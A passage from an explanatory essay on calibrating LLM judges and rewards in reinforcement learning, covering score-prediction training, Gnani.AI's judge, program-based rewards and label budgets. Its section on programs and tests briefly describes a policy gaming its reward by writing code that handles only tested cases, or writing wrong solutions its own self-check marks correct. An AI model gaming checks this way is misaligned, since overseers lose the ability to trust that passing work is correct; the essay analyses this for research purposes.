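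where quality is GPT-5.4's average score for the first three attributes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the error is the gap between predicted and actual scores on all five. After each short phase of reinforcement learning, a second phase trains the model on GPT-5.4's actual scores. It updates only on the tokens that contain the predictions, so that it doesn't directly train the answers.

The researchers repeated this cycle 15 times on the same 160 prompts. On a held-out set of prompts, the squared term, which they call calibration, rose from 0.632 to 0.731 for Qwen3-4B, meaning the typical error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 prompts, reached 0.675. GPT-5.4 scored new answers to the 160 prompts in every cycle, so the model received more outside help than the number of prompts suggests. The researchers repeat the second phase because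 predictions learned only at the start would describe answers that the model no longer writes.

A high value of this measure means that the model predicts GPT-5.4's scores well, but not that its stated probabilities match how often events occur. The reward can even discourage honest uncertainty. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give an answer all 4s or all 8s across the attributes. Predicting 6 throughout gives a squared term of 0.60, but predicting 4 throughout gives 0.65 on average, so the model does better by predicting one of the two outcomes than by predicting the midpoint.

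### A judge with a separate calibration reward

The judge in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* was rewarded for calibration as well as accuracy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully what appears to be the same judge, which the Indian company Gnani.AI built to train a model for English and Indian languages. The judge reasons about two answers, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks one against the other. It earns 4 points for choosing the right answer, loses points in proportion to how far its scores and ranking are from the labels, and loses 8 points if the software cannot read its verdict.

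The separate calibration term explains how accuracy could level off early while calibration kept changing. The training algorithm compares several judgments of the same pair, and in 78% of cases they all chose the same answer. The accuracy reward is then the same for every judgment and provides no training signal, but the calibration term still does because the judgments differ in their distance from the labelled scores.

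During training, the distance between the judge's distribution of rankings and the labelled distribution fell from 0.327 to 0.083 with no loss of accuracy. This distance is a weak test of calibration, since a judge that assigned rankings at random in the right proportions would have a distance of zero. The developers kept the version from step 100 because later versions were worse on both measures.

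Training used 262,834 examples. About 72% came from a set of Indian-language comparisons that Gemini Flash had labelled, and nobody had checked its judgments against human preferences in those languages.

With the finished judge held fixed, the policy it trained improved by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark. But the policy also began putting short factual answers in full sentences, and its scores for extracting answers from a passage fell by 24 to 38 points. In translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The judge's calibration reward did not prevent these losses in behaviour that its comparisons did not reward.

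### Programs and tests as the reward

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It can compare a numerical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check each step of a formal proof. Such a reward doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, so the model can't raise it just by becoming more certain. The model can still exploit gaps in what the program checks, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases.

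He and colleagues also count self-verification as an external reward, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. They test this on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding that $25\times3-7=68$ takes some search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. They report that self-verification kept improving the model without the collapse they saw with intrinsic rewards, but they call the evidence for external rewards preliminary.

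"Self-verification" can refer to two different training loops. If a scoring function does the arithmetic, the reward is correct regardless of the model's own judgment. If the model does the arithmetic and its verdict becomes the reward, the model is still judging itself, though on an easier task, and the policy could learn to write incorrect solutions that the model marks as correct. Steady improvement on Countdown supports external checking only to the extent that a scoring function supplied the reward. Even then, it shows improved accuracy, not that the model's confidence was well calibrated.

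Existing text can provide another external reward. Methods described by He and colleagues reward a model for predicting the next part of a document, or for reconstructing an input from its own output. These methods need no new human labels, but they test how well the model knows the text, not whether it can tell which of two answers a reader would prefer.

Most preferences can't be checked by a program. Raj and colleagues point out that a program can grade mathematics, multiple choice and output format, but not open-ended helpfulness. Even on checkable tasks, a program settles a comparison only when one answer passes and the other fails. If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, this happens in a share $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is half when $p$ is 50% but only 18% when $p$ is 90%. As the policy improves, more comparisons depend on style, clarity and other qualities that the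 program doesn't measure.

Raj and colleagues found a related problem when they took 70% of their prompts from tasks scored by the judge and 30% from tasks scored by programs. Their training method discards any group of 16 answers that all earn the same reward. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups. In practice, the filter removed 35 to 49% of the program-scored groups and none of the judge-scored groups, so the training mix was about 80% judge-scored and 20% program-scored. Anyone who relies on programs to keep a judge accurate should therefore measure how many program-scored groups remain after filtering.

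### How many labels, and how often?

The label counts below are the numbers used in the experiments, not minimum requirements.

| Check | Outside information used | What it offers | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CallM | 709 to 73,900 labelled comparisons per dataset | Small average error in groups that its inputs reveal | When the judge or the answers change |
| SCOPE | 1,000 labelled comparisons per benchmark | A limit on the average error of accepted verdicts | When the judge or the answers change |
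| DIAL | A few hundred human votes or more, plus many model verdicts | A ranking of models | When new models enter the ranking |
| Predicting GPT-5.4's scores | 160 prompts, with new scores in each of 15 cycles | Closer agreement with GPT-5.4, without a guaranteed limit | Every cycle |
| Gnani.AI's judge | 262,834 labelled examples | Better scores on the labelled data, without a guaranteed limit | When the answers move away from that data |
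| Programs and tests | A known answer or a set of tests for each task | Correctness on whatever the program tests | When the policy finds a gap |

SCOPE can work with fewer labels, but it needs at least 10 accepted comparisons without an error for a 10% target and at least 100 for a 1% target. With so few, one error can force it to reject every comparison.

Measuring calibration takes more labels. To estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points, at 95% confidence, we need about 320 labelled comparisons, or 8% of the 3,964 pairs in the first round of Yuan and colleagues' loop. Estimating the accuracy of ten separate groups would take about 3,200 labels, which is most of the pairs in the round. With that many human labels, the loop might as well train on them directly. But groups such as "longer answer" and "first position" overlap, so one label can count towards several of them.

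None of these experiments shows how soon a correction stops working in a self-judging loop. Huang and colleagues' comparison of calibration schedules doesn't either, because their model's weights stayed fixed between rounds. The cautious choice is to label a small random sample of the current policy's pairs in every round and refit the correction when the gap between the judge's confidence and accuracy grows. The sample has to include pairs the judge is certain about, because mistakes on those do the most damage.

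### Whose verdicts do the labels represent?

A correction makes the judge agree with whoever supplied the labels. One dataset in the CallM experiments contains safety-related prompts, and the researchers treated the more helpful answer as correct. A judge corrected on those labels would learn to predict helpfulness, even when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

Pooling raters who disagree can produce a preference rate that fits none of them. Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that prefers A 80% of the time, and the other 40% to a group that prefers A 30% of the time. A calibrated judge reports the pooled rate of 60%, which is 20 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second. CallM's groups don't solve this, because its inputs describe the answers and not the raters. Adding each rater's group as an input could help, but every group would then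 need enough labels of its own. DIAL also pools all human votes, and Cai and colleagues leave differences between people to later work.

Disagreement among readers also affects which verdicts a filter accepts. If readers split 70 to 30 on a pair, even the best possible judge will contradict a randomly chosen reader 30% of the time. At a 10% error target, SCOPE can accept only a limited number of such pairs, so a training loop that uses it would train mostly on comparisons where people agree. This avoids imposing the majority's taste on contested questions but leaves the policy with little guidance on them.

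Labels from another model are cheaper, but they include that model's mistakes. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence, and an outside model agrees with its verdict 90% of the time. The judge is perfectly calibrated to the outside model. If readers agree with the outside model on only 80% of the same pairs, the judge's accuracy against readers could be between 70% and 90%, depending on how many of its disagreements with the outside model fall on pairs that model got wrong.

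Testing against more judge models helps only with mistakes that the judges don't share. Zhang, Shan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rescore their models' answers, and the trained model still predicted the scores better than the untrained one, so it probably hadn't learned only GPT-5.4's quirks. But the researchers had no human ratings of these answers and acknowledge that their results may inherit the judges' biases. A few hundred human ratings of the same answers would show how far the three judges' scores differ from what people prefer.
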